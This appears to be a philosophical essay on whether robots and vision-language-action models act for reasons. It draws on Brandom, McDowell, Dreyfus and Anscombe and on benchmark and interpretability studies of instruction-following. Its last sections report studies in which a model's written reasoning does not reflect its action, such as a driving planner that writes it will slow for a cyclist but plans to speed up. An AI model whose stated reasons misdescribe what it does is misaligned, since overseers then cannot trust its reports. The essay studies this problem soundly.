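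People judge whether a trainee waiter has understood why full cups should stay on the table by noticing whether he makes an exception for a cup with a lid, whether he is careful with the soup as well, and whether he moves the cup anyway when the table is about to collapse. The tests for a robot are much the same. A critic who says that a robot that passes all these tests is only a more elaborate detector, and does not recognise the reason, ought to say what is missing.

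McDowell can object that the robot still lacks the ability to ask whether a consideration is a good reason. Those who think reasons-responsiveness comes in degrees may answer that this ability also has parts, which children acquire over several years. This is plausible, but tests that vary only the good reasons do not measure that ability. A robot could make the right exceptions for lids and collapsing tables and still accept a bad reason, such as that it should leave the cup because today is Tuesday.

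## Answerability as a standing among people who give reasons

On the fourth view, rationality consists in taking part in exchanges of reasons. A rational agent has a standing among people who ask each other for reasons, and when she acts for a reason, they may ask her to justify it. For example, a waiter who says he left a cup because it is Tuesday can expect somebody to ask what Tuesday has to do with it. If he has no answer, his colleagues will reject the explanation, and if he gives many like it, they may stop asking him for reasons at all.

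Robert Brandom developed the best-known version of this view in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Like McDowell, his colleague at Pittsburgh, he starts from Sellars's space of reasons. Brandom adds that "because the space of reasons is a normative space, it is a social space" (quoted in Sparrow and Flenady, *The Testimony Gap*, 2025). McDowell began with answerability to the world, that is, with whether the cup is as the waiter takes it to be. Brandom puts answerability to other people at the centre. The staff can't make the cup full by agreeing that it is, but they can hold the waiter responsible for saying that it is.

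### Commitment, entitlement and score

Brandom often discusses a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. The parrot may be as reliable as a person with good eyesight, and anyone who knows this can infer from a squawk that something red is nearby. But Brandom says that the parrot only labels things, whereas a person who says the same words describes them. She commits herself to the thing being coloured, and she is not entitled to call it green as well. Anyone who says that an object is made wholly of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. For Brandom, having a concept largely means knowing what follows from applying it and what applying it rules out.

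What follows from a claim can include actions. In another of his examples, a two-year-old walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire. She isn't about to grab her favourite toy and run, so she does not yet understand what she has said.

To make a claim is therefore to undertake a commitment, which the speaker may or may not be entitled to. For Brandom, many claims stand until somebody has grounds to question them, and then the speaker has to defend the claim or give it up. Listeners keep score of what each speaker is committed to, including consequences the speaker has not noticed, and of which commitments the speaker is entitled to.

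Sarkar (2018), in *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI*, describes giving reasons as a game with counters. A player who signs an offer of employment puts that counter in her commitment box, along with the counters that follow from it, such as coming to work at nine. If she also claims a travel allowance, the personnel manager may deny that it follows, and she must then defend the claim or take it out of her entitlement box. Sarkar proposes restructuring an actor-critic algorithm to work this way. An ordinary critic is far from being a scorekeeper like the manager. It can make a robot less likely to tilt a cup the same way again, but the actor has no way to ask what was wrong with the tilt, whereas a new employee can ask which clause excludes the allowance.

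### The robot's claim about the cup

Suppose the robot says, "I left it because it is full." If this is a claim in Brandom's sense, it commits the robot to the further claims that the cup is not empty, has no room for milk, and is likely to spill if somebody tips it. It also commits the robot to treating fullness as a reason for leaving cups, so the robot should leave the next full cup too, unless there is a relevant difference. The word "because" adds a claim about what produced the movement, which needs its own evidence.

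The robot could be entitled to say that the cup is full because its camera shows coffee near the rim and it has usually been right about such cups. Its entitlement to use this as a reason rests instead on the fact that full cups tend to spill when moved. Other people can then rely on what the robot says. A waiter may tell the owner that the cup is full and, if she doubts it, refer her to the robot, which then has to answer for the claim.

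The owner might say that the "coffee" is a brown glaze inside an empty cup. The robot then needs better evidence than its first look, such as having seen the surface ripple when a guest bumped the table. Or she might accept that the cup is full but point out that the robot carried a full cup to the kitchen ten minutes ago. The robot could reply that the earlier cup had a lid, admit that carrying it was a mistake, or withdraw the reason. She might also object that the guests have gone home, so the cup has to go to the kitchen anyway, and the fact that it is full is only a reason to carry it slowly. Repeating "it is full" would not answer any of these objections.

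The robot would have to keep score on other people too. Brandom points out that someone can consider herself a good chess player, but whether she is one depends on whether players she recognises as good also recognise her as good. He thinks the standing of a rational agent involves the same mutual recognition. If the owner called a brimming cup empty and told the robot to fetch it, a scorekeeper would notice the conflict and question her. A robot that simply fetched the cup might be able to answer for itself, but it would not be holding anyone else to account.

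One objection to this view is that people can be unfair about whom they recognise. If the staff of a café ignored everything a foreign waiter said, he would not become irrational. Brandom could reply that a community can discover it was wrong to withhold recognition, since he models the growth of norms on judge-made law, in which later judges may overturn a ruling whose reasons do not hold up. But then the staff must have overlooked something about the waiter, and the obvious candidate is his ability to give and assess reasons. So even on the social view, a robot's standing depends heavily on what it can do.

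### Can a machine play the game?

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to defend the possibility of rational machines. His main premises are that any AI system that can play Brandom's game of giving reasons and asking others for theirs can have a place in the space of reasons, and that the complexity of a deep neural network does not stop the system from being a rational agent. It follows that a robot cannot be excluded just because its network is too complicated to understand.

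This seems right about complexity. Nobody can trace a waiter's answer through his brain, but his colleagues only need an answer they can assess. Marchettoni thinks his conclusion reopens the debate about how transparent algorithms should be. This is understandable, because a player owes the others reasons, and a complete map of its weights would not be a reason. But his argument is conditional, and it leaves open whether any existing robot can play.

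Sparrow and Flenady, who also rely on Brandom, reach a much less friendly conclusion:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. Therefore, machines cannot assert anything, and what they output is not by itself a reason for anyone to believe or do anything.

The disagreement is about the second premise. If it is true, no machine can play the game, however simple or complicated its network. To keep open the possibility that a machine can play, Marchettoni has to deny the premise or hold that the game requires a lesser kind of responsibility than the one machines lack.

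Sparrow and Flenady support the premise partly by pointing to a near consensus among writers on the ethics of AI. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they also argue that we can hold someone responsible only if it makes sense to think of her as feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and that we tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. A humanoid appearance would not change their view, because they hold that no amount of behaviour could establish that a machine really feels something. They admit that this argument is controversial, but say that their conclusion needs only the premise, whatever the reason for accepting it.

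In a note they observe that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop when a light turns red, or be held responsible for failing to stop. This is a reasonable complaint about a chatbot, and it matches the example of the two-year-old. Only the part about responsibility applies to a robot, which can stop at the light and leave alone the cup that it calls full.

"Responsible" seems to mean two things in the argument. In Brandom's theory, a speaker owes others a justification and must give up what she cannot defend. The argument about faces concerns whether somebody could deserve punishment or feel remorse. Sparrow and Flenady connect the two by noting that people feel shame about bad claims and that professions punish serious errors. That is true of doctors, but a waiter who misjudges a cup usually just admits the mistake and picks it up. Unless withdrawing a claim under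 challenge requires a capacity for remorse, machines might have the first kind of responsibility without the second.

To be answerable, a robot that is often wrong would have to act on criticism. If the staff merely stopped believing it, they would be treating it as people treat a faulty thermometer. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami in holding that someone committed to a norm is ready to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better. Such a commitment makes a system accountable when it breaks the norm; without it, the system merely conforms, even if it never makes a mistake.

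Fleig-Goldstein denies that a commitment is just a disposition, since someone prone to getting hooked on social media isn't thereby committed to scrolling. Marchettoni, by contrast, suggested in an earlier essay on Brandom that talk of normative attitudes can be translated into talk of dispositions. If he was right, a robot that reliably defended, withdrew and questioned claims would have everything normative attitudes involve.

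Fleig-Goldstein wants a test that engineers can apply without first identifying a network's beliefs. He proposes that a system is committed to a norm if and only if it can keep performing as well as its resources allow by changing its strategy when its internal limits change. For example, a robot that lost half its computing time might stop estimating the level in every cup and treat all doubtful ones as full. It is hard to see why this ability, though impressive, should be sufficient for commitment to a norm, because the robot could have it and still ignore a colleague who told it that it had misjudged a cup.

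*If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* takes a middle position, arguing that language models can learn to follow rules of inference only to the extent that people hold them accountable for what they produce. Parents similarly ask a small child why she hit her brother well before she can give much of an answer. If people become accountable partly by being treated as accountable, then the fact that a robot isn't accountable now doesn't show that it never could be. But it isn't obvious that lowering the probability of a sentence during training counts as holding anything to account.

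For Sparrow and Flenady, a machine's words can support a belief or an action only if a person vouches for them. If the café's owner has watched the robot for a year and is known for her good judgement, she can tell the staff to trust it about cups without understanding its weights. If a guest gets scalded, though, "the robot said so" is at best an excuse. The owner has to defend her decision to rely on the robot, and others may decide that she was wrong. On this account, the robot's "it is full" enters the space of reasons as her commitment.

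The staff are likely to talk as if the robot had made a commitment of its own. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we cannot describe what sophisticated chatbots do without ascribing commitments and entitlements to them, and that this creates a new kind of responsibility gap. For example, a guest might reasonably think the robot has promised her a fresh coffee, though no person has promised her anything.

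### Rouse's two senses of "conceptual"

Skilled action often involves no claims, as with most of what a waiter does in a shift. Rouse (2015), in *Articulating the World*, applies the idea of a standing to such action and uses it to reconcile Dreyfus with McDowell. He says "conceptual" can describe either an operative process, in which a concept is present in someone's mind or helps cause what she does, or a normative status. A performance has this status if it is appropriate to assess it by rational norms and it can mostly meet them. According to Rouse, Dreyfus has the process in mind and McDowell the status. A grandmaster with two seconds for a move may not be thinking about rooks, as Dreyfus says, but his move may still be answerable to the rules and strategy of chess.

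Rouse argues that Dreyfus needs the status as well. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Haugeland, in which a bird avoids yellow butterflies but eats one oddly mottled yellow kind. Nothing in the bird's behaviour shows that it was trying to avoid all yellow butterflies and got the colour of the mottled ones wrong, rather than avoiding just the ones it avoids. Likewise, if grandmasters only responded to felt tensions on the board, a blunder that most of them make at speed would just be how grandmasters respond to that position. Since it plainly is a blunder, the norms of chess must already apply to their play.

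The reviewer who found "To get him out" banal also rejects this reconciliation. On the reviewer's reading, Dreyfus would agree that people can assess what experts do, but only coarsely. A coach can say that a throw was late, but neither the coach nor the player can assess the many small sensitivities that made the other throws good, because analysis produces competence, which the expert has moved beyond. So if McDowell accepted Dreyfus's description of skill, he would have to give up the claim that experience is open to conceptual understanding throughout.

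Rouse partly answers this. He allows that grandmasters may recognise patterns that nobody can express except by recognising them, but he says this counts as skill only because it conforms to the rules and helps them play well. So we can tell from the game that a response was bad, even if no one can describe the response. That is enough to count the blunder as a mistake, but it doesn't restore McDowell's stronger claim, because judging a throw by where it landed is different from judging the player's reason for letting go when he did.

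### A policy that cannot speak

Suppose a robot clears tables alongside human staff, using a policy that neither takes in nor produces language. The staff put back cups it should have left and send recordings of its mistakes to engineers, who retrain it. People rightly assess this robot all day. If the status Rouse defines required only this, the robot would already have it. Its lack of language and of anything resembling a concept among its weights would not matter, because Rouse does not define the status by what goes on inside.

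Rouse says that grandmasters "could and would" hold their own play accountable to the norms of chess, whereas the staff who work with the robot hold its work accountable for it. Haugeland called the intentionality of animals "ersatz" because we can credit them with aims only by standards that we set for them, much as we say that a heart is supposed to pump blood. The robot seems to be in the same position. If it leaves full cups but carries off full glasses, the staff call this a mistake because they want full glasses left too. On Rouse's view, even successful retraining doesn't change this, because correcting a mistake takes more than changing one's response for the better.

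Some philosophers think that Brandom was wrong to require language. *Brandom and the brutes* argues that there is no good reason to restrict his theory to language users, and Crelier, in *La agencia intencional no humana a la luz de razones*, uses empirical evidence to criticise the view that only creatures that can give and understand reasons in words are intentional agents. An ordinary case also supports this position. If a colleague asks a human waiter who has lost his voice why he left a full cup behind, he can still point to its rim. If she then points to another full cup that he carried earlier, he can show her its lid.

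Being unable to speak does not by itself prevent a robot from being answerable, but a policy trained only to move cups does nothing that serves as an answer. Engineers could train it to point at the cup's rim whenever someone frowned, though it would then only be repeating a trained response. Its gestures would count as answers only if they varied with what a colleague was questioning, and if the robot treated the next cup differently when her objection was good.

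## Does language shape the robot's perception and movement?

Dreyfus and McDowell agree that adults have bodily skills and can reason. They disagree about how learning to reason affects those skills, and positions on robots first diverge over this question. If reason leaves perception and movement as they were, a robot could have one part that perceives and moves skillfully and another that talks, and we could learn nothing about the first from what the second says. If reason changes perception and movement, a robot that acts for reasons would need language, or whatever language gives people, to shape how it sees and moves.

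### Two pictures of a rational animal

The philosopher Matthew Boyle named the two pictures in 2016. On the additive view, people perceive and move as other animals do, and can also reason. On the transformative view, the ability to reason changes what perceiving and acting are in the creature that has it. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward (2025) compares the additive view to a plain cupcake with chocolate frosting and the transformative view, which he prefers, to a cupcake with the chocolate baked in.

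Ward imagines that he and a dog called Nelly both see a donut on his desk. Like the dog in McDowell's example, Nelly can't ask whether she has a good reason to act. On an additive view, this difference between her and Ward arises only after they see the donut. Ward thinks it already affects how they see it, because he could also judge that what he sees is so, doubt it, or offer it as a reason.

Dreyfus's picture of bodily skill as a ground floor, with knowledge in the storeys above, looks additive. Ward classifies it that way, though he notes that Dreyfus never used the label, which Boyle introduced later. Dreyfus came to accept that a transformative view can also give bodily skill a special role in explaining the mind. His account of learning also fits the building image badly, because his driver and chess player start with rules and deliberation, which belong to the upper floors, and become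 absorbed only after long practice.

Ward's main objection, which he calls the conversion problem, is that Dreyfus has to explain how absorbed experience could give the waiter a reason he can think about. Dreyfus recognised this problem himself. Ward adds that Dreyfus describes absorbed experience at length and expects the descriptions to be accurate. If thought had no access to that experience, nothing in the experience could make one description more accurate than another.

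This is a problem for anyone who holds that reflection can never draw on absorbed experience. Dreyfus could make the weaker claim that reflection makes something new out of the experience, as people do when they put a smell into words, but he would still have to explain what justifies the words. Ward also has to explain how growing up among people who give reasons could change perception. He points to the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that infants start with general-purpose learning and a few social and emotional dispositions, and that immersion in a culture builds new abilities from these. This research programme is promising, but the explanation is far from complete.

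Ward also considers the view that reason is only more bodily skill of the same kind. Shaun Gallagher, who may hold this view, points out that people do mathematics partly by handling beads and written symbols. Ward replies that, on this view, a mathematician looking at an unfinished proof would differ from a moth at a light bulb only in complexity, even though the mathematician grasps why a step is a good one.

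*The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility* (Nagase, 2026) defends McDowell by asking how a person acquired the capacity to see as she does and how she maintains it. Philosophers usually ask instead what the contents of an experience are like, which considers only a moment of someone's life. Nagase calls a capacity systematically rational if its owner can improve it by actively using the connections among the features of a situation.

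An expert radiologist can detect a lesion in an X-ray in under 200 milliseconds, which is too fast for a voluntary eye movement. To acquire this ability, she first learned that fluid in the lungs blocks X-rays differently from air, and that blocked rays leave the plate white. She then trained herself to pick out white traces in the lungs and disregard the bones. Her knowledge has shaped what she sees, even though she has no time to consult it while looking.

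Nagase thinks such rationality comes in degrees and that bees have some of it. They navigate by the sun and gravity outside the hive and by smell inside it, but they cannot combine these abilities to plan a route through the hive to a point beyond it. People can connect far more of their abilities, partly because they can use a word they learned in one setting in any other.

### How language training reaches the arm

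A vision-language-action model learns language before it learns to move, unlike an infant. Engineers start with a network already trained on images and text, called the backbone. They often attach a smaller network, the action expert, which turns the backbone's results into targets for the robot's joints. They must then decide how much the backbone should change as the model learns to move.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that the usual method can damage the backbone's grasp of instructions. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, a number for how much the error would grow if the weight increased slightly. Consider a toy model with two weights. The backbone multiplies its input x by w, and the action expert multiplies the result by v, so the movement is a = vwx. If the operator's movement was t and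 the error is (a − t)², the gradient for the backbone's weight is

2(a − t) × v × x

The weight w reflects long training on images and text, but v is new and starts at a random value. Let x = 1, w = 2 and t = 1. If v starts at 0.2, the gradient is −0.24 and training raises w, but if v starts at −0.5, the gradient is 2 and training lowers w. So at first, random numbers in the action expert determine how training changes the backbone. Driess and colleagues think this kind of interference explains why π0, the predecessor of π0.5, picked up a piece of trash when they told it to put a spoon in the bin.

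Freezing the backbone protects what it has already learned, but a robot with a frozen backbone scored 0% at folding shirts, evidently because a network trained only on web images and text lacks much of what controlling an arm requires. Driess and colleagues instead let the action expert use the backbone's results but stopped the action expert's gradients from passing back into the backbone. The backbone learned about movement separately, by predicting recorded movements as if they were words, while also training on ordinary captions and questions about pictures.

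Robots trained in this way followed instructions better than π0, which needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing tables. Models trained without blocking the gradients could also follow instructions well if their training included enough ordinary images and text. Those data especially helped robots handle unfamiliar objects. But Driess and colleagues say their robots still sometimes ignore instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data.

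A talking planner on top of a separate walking controller is clearly an additive design, because engineers could replace the planner without changing how the legs work. A frozen backbone with a new action expert is also additive, though here movement is added to language. The failure of this design suggests that a new ability cannot always be added to a finished one. The design that Driess and colleagues recommend is closer to the transformative picture. It blocks gradients only during training. In use, each movement depends on features that the backbone computes from the image and the instruction together, and learning about movement has changed those features.

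Even so, a wiring diagram shows only that the instruction can affect the movement, not how much it does. Nagase also holds that questions about the format and architecture of perception are irrelevant to McDowell's point.

### Changing the words and moving the objects

Most experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, on which good policies succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that such scores mean little, because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks apart from barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm still responded to "pick up the salad dressing" by grasping the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty space. Replacing the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" hardly changed the arm's movement.

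*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent for four of them. OpenVLA is openly available, OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of it, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs movements as word-like units.

| Model | Standard test | Reworded instruction | Moved camera | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
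| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 37.2 |

Rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' success rates by 25.3 percentage points on average, less than most of the other changes did. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models coped with new wording because the wording had little effect on them in the first place. This can't fully explain the results for OpenVLA, whose success rate fell by almost 50 points. But when they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, it picked out objects about as successfully as before. They then asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the usual instruction was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to keep fetching the soup.

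The tomato sauce is much stronger evidence than the missing instruction, because when the scene makes the task obvious, a robot can succeed whether or not it uses the instruction. A waiter who clears the same table every evening would probably clear it even if his manager only mumbled, and we wouldn't conclude from this that he didn't understand English.

How much a robot policy needs its instruction depends on the scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction to a modified π0 with a generic command such as "do something". The model still succeeded 96.2% of the time on the tasks that vary the object, but only 5.4% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene. Choosing one of the ten at random would succeed at most 10% of the time.

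*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a benchmark that pairs familiar scenes with different but feasible instructions. Models often did what they had learned to do in the scene instead of following the instruction. The paper proposes running the policy with and without the instruction and exaggerating the difference. For example, if the arm would move 10 centimetres to the left without the instruction and 8 with it, tripling the 2-centimetre difference would make it move 4. This could make a robot more obedient, but engineers, rather than the policy, would be deciding how much the instruction affects the robot's movement.

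The training data may largely explain these failures. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. A network trained on the same few sentences paired with the same few scenes can reproduce the recorded movements without distinguishing the sentences. If so, the failures are stronger evidence of a problem with the recordings than of a limit on what this kind of network could learn.

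Some of the failures would trouble Dreyfus as much as McDowell. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. An arm that reaches for where a bottle used to be isn't responding to what the situation solicits. A rabbit would adjust if a carrot were moved. Zhou and colleagues also found that a model could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when given a single instruction to do both. The model is a little like Nagase's bees, whose abilities work separately but don't combine.

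Newer models do better on some of these tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, a policy that uses a Qwen3.5 language model, succeeded on 96.75% of standard LIBERO trials and, without extra training for the altered versions, on 80.03% of the 10,030 in LIBERO-Plus. With reworded instructions it succeeded 83.86% of the time, well above π0's 61.0% but only slightly above OpenVLA-OFT's 81.5% a year earlier. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the correct movement, so a robot could do well either by understanding the new wording or by ignoring it.

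### Turning up "fast"

Instead of changing the instruction, researchers can change what happens inside the network. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + …

Training fixes the vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, while their multipliers f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on depend on the current input x. Each vector makes some output words more probable and others less probable. Häon and colleagues selected groups of 10 or 20 vectors that favoured words to do with being fast or slow, and set their multipliers to a fixed value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. The hand's displacement was on average 27.73% greater with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. The difference was statistically significant in all ten comparisons,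 though its size ranged from negligible to large.

OpenVLA was trained only to reproduce recorded movements, and nothing in that training specified that neurons associated with the word "fast" should produce larger ones. So something the network learned from language does seem to affect how the arm moves. Häon and colleagues also found units that stand for movements mixed in with words at every layer, although they were most common in the last. No single layer separated language from movement. In Ward's terms, language seems more like chocolate mixed into the batter than frosting added on top.

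But the "fast" neurons may only control speed, even though they are associated with the word. The experiment doesn't show that the robot could also use them to judge that a tram is faster than a bus, which it would have to be able to do to have the concept in McDowell's sense. The follow-up study *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses such neurons as controls, adjusting them during a movement to produce the desired motion.

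Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, traced the effect of altering instructions through the layers of π0.5 and NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.7. They ran each model with the original instruction and with an altered one, copied internal values from the original run into the altered run one layer at a time, and measured how the predicted movement changed. Because this method is slow, they used an approximation for most layers and checked it against the exact method on some of them. They sampled 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings.

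Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", produced some of the strongest reactions in both models. Naming an object that was not in the scene made little difference, and in GR00T it had almost the same effect as replacing the object's name with a synonym. This is odd if the models understand their instructions, because only the synonym leaves the meaning of the request unchanged.

The results for GR00T are more trustworthy than those for π0.5, because the approximation's correlation with the exact method was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every prediction with the original recorded movement, so they can show that the word "left" matters to the movement, but not that the robot goes left when someone says it.

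The failure may come after the network has connected the words with the scene. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read this connection from a network's internal values. The probes succeeded over 99% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the problem is in the pathway that produces the action. Wulff and Cangelosi report that Grant's team also found that policies adapted to particular tasks relied almost entirely on vision. When the team gave such a policy an empty instruction but inserted the visual values from a normal run, it behaved almost as usual.

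If that is right, these policies resemble the cistern with a language model attached. The network contains information about which object the person meant, but that information has little effect on how the arm moves.

### Would following instructions be enough?

Suppose a later robot passed all these tests. It could carry out any of fifty instructions in the same scene, many of them new to it, and it would stop if someone asked for an umbrella that wasn't there. Turning up its features for "full" would make it leave an empty cup and carry an empty soup bowl slowly. This would be good evidence that what the network had learned from language was guiding the arm, and that the robot wasn't just replaying a familiar movement. Philosophers who think reasons-responsiveness comes in degrees could count this as progress, since a request is often a reason and the robot's behaviour would vary with the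 request.

A defender of the transformative view could still point to trained sheepdogs, which circle the flock one way on one command and the other way on another, in the same field with the same sheep. A sheepdog therefore passes the kind of test that OpenVLA-OFT failed with the tomato sauce. But McDowell and Ward would not say that the commands had given the dog's perception a conceptual form, because the dog still can't ask whether what it sees is a good reason to run left. Nor does a person need an instruction for her movements to have that form. McDowell thinks a waiter's conceptual capacities are at work even when he clears tables in silence, without anyone telling him what to do.

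A more relevant experiment would test whether the robot uses the same representation to move and to judge. Researchers could alter the features that turn the arm away from a full cup, then ask the robot whether the cup has room for milk or is fuller than the jug, and see whether its answers also change. If the movement and the answers changed together in sensible ways, the robot would have something the sheepdog lacks. That would come close to Ward's requirement that what guides an action be available for thought. He would still want to know whether the robot could reject the fact that the cup is full as a reason. Researchers would also need separate tests to find out whether a robot's words explain its movements at all.

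The robots that Driess and colleagues trained handled unfamiliar objects better because of what their networks had learned from captions and pictures, so general knowledge did improve a bodily skill. But the radiologist used her knowledge to retrain her own eyes, while the robots' training depended on engineers who chose the data and an optimisation procedure that changed the weights. By Nagase's definition, the robots did not improve the skill themselves.

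Nagase credits bees with some systematic rationality because they exploit connections among cues as they fly, and he doesn't claim that any bee set out to improve its navigation. If that is enough, a robot that uses connections between words and objects to handle something new should also qualify to some low degree. Requiring a creature to work actively on its own abilities would exclude the robot, but it seems to exclude the bee too.

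## Does the robot's stated reason explain its action?

A waiter who is asked why he left a cup on the table can usually answer at once, without having watched himself leave it. Elizabeth Anscombe based her account of action on this ability. In *Intention* (1957), she held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person was unaware of what he was doing, or knew about it only by observation. A man who drums his fingers without noticing may work out afterwards that he did it because he was nervous, as a bystander could, but nervousness was not his reason for drumming.

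When a robot outputs "the cup is full, leave it" and then leaves the cup, it seems to have given its reason in advance. The sentence might express the reason for which the robot acted. But it might only describe what the arm is about to do, as "moving the gripper away from the cup" would. Or it might be a reconstruction, an explanation that fits the cup and the movement but that someone watching a video could have given equally well. A reconstruction can happen to be correct, but the sentence expresses the robot's reason only if it comes from whatever led the robot to act.

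### How a robot learns to write before it moves

Language models solve many hard problems more reliably if they generate intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted this technique to robot arms in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Before each movement, their policy generates a rewording of the task, a plan, the current step, a direction such as "move left", and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects. This takes about 350 tokens, the word-like units that such models output, while the movement takes seven.

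The operators who recorded the demonstrations had not written down any reasons, so Zawalski and colleagues used other models to supply them. They used one model to generate a description of each scene, and a program to calculate from the recorded positions which way the arm went over the next four time steps. They then gave Google's Gemini model the instruction, the description and the list of movements, and it produced a plan with a brief explanation of each movement. The explanations in the training data are therefore reconstructions. For example, if an operator had moved right to avoid a cable, the generated explanation might well have been that the bowl was on the right.

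The trained robot's own text need not be a reconstruction, because it comes before the movement and can affect it. If z stands for the text, the calculation is

π(a, z | o, l) = π(a | z, o, l) × π(z | o, l)

The first factor on the right contains the image o and the instruction l as well as the text z, so the network could compute the movement from the image and instruction without using the text. Training does little to prevent this, because the text, image and instruction nearly always agree in the recordings.

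Training on the text raised success on a real arm from 44% to 66% with the usual camera position and from 30% to 64% with a new one. The text also made some failures easier to diagnose. When the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its text showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. Zawalski and colleagues found that text and movement often agreed, but they acknowledged that the model could state a plan and then not follow it.

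Later systems train the text differently. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) first trains the model to imitate annotated reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning to reward text and movements together when the task succeeds. This favours text that helps the robot succeed, whether or not it accurately explains why the robot moved. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) plans in the network's internal values, from which the system can produce words. Those words would be closer to an answer given on request than to a step in producing the movement.

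### Does the robot need the text?

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) asked why learning to write reasoning improves a policy. The text might help while the robot is working. Learning to produce it might instead teach the network to pick out useful features of the scene, in which case the robot could do without the text after training. Or the extra tokens might simply give the network more computation.

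To separate these explanations, they trained one policy with the reasoning randomly left out of some examples, so that it could also run without text. In simulation, this policy succeeded 76.4% of the time without text, compared with 76.6% for a policy that always wrote its reasoning and 67.4% for one never trained on reasoning. Meaningless extra tokens lowered success to about 64%, so extra computation did not explain the benefit. In these tasks, nearly all the benefit came from learning to write the reasoning during training, rather than from writing it while performing the task.

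The text mattered more on a real arm than in simulation. The policy that wrote its reasoning succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the one trained with omissions and 50.5% for the plain one. A fourth policy, which had learned to write reasoning before it learned to move, reached 69.4% without producing any text. With only about 110 trials for each policy, the gap between 77.5% and 69.4% could be due to chance, but the gap between 77.5% and 60.4% probably is not. Without text, the robot tended to pick up the wrong object or hit obstacles. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks were so repetitive that the network had absorbed what the text would have contained.

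They also found successful runs in which the text contained false statements about the scene, so at least some of what the robot wrote was not needed for success.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that its model did better on tasks with several steps when "thinking" was on than when it was off. The paper suggests that the model first turns "sort the clothes" into something like "move the gripper to the left", for which it can draw on its training in language and images, and then has only a simple instruction to turn into movement. This plausibly explains why a plan helps. But "move the gripper to the left" is an instruction, not a reason, and turning thinking off removes the whole text, so the comparison cannot show which parts of it mattered.

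### When the arm does something else

Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's record differs from what is in the basket, the record is wrong. But if the basket differs from the shopping list because the man picked up the wrong thing, the mistake is in what he did. A statement of intention is like the shopping list, so an action that doesn't match it doesn't necessarily show that the statement was false.

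In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found many mismatches of this kind. On familiar tasks, their policy's written plans were correct every time, and most failures came from the movement. In one case the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. A person can also mean to pick up one thing and knock over another, so the plan may still have guided the robot's movement. But the movement may equally have had nothing to do with the plan, and a single failure doesn't show which happened.

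To reduce the mismatch, Wu and colleagues had the policy propose ten sequences of movements and simulated the result of each. A separate model then compared the results with the written plan, and the robot carried out the first sequence that passed. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% on new combinations of tasks. The plan now affects what the robot does, because a different plan would lead the checker to choose different movements. But this effect comes through the checker, and the policy that proposes the movements might still make little use of its own plan.

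The mismatch between stated reason and action is more worrying in self-driving cars. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add hazards such as falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. One planner produced text saying it should slow down for a cyclist, but it planned to speed up. The team distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy arrived at its action. They had earlier compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the planned path even where the accompanying text stayed the same or got worse.

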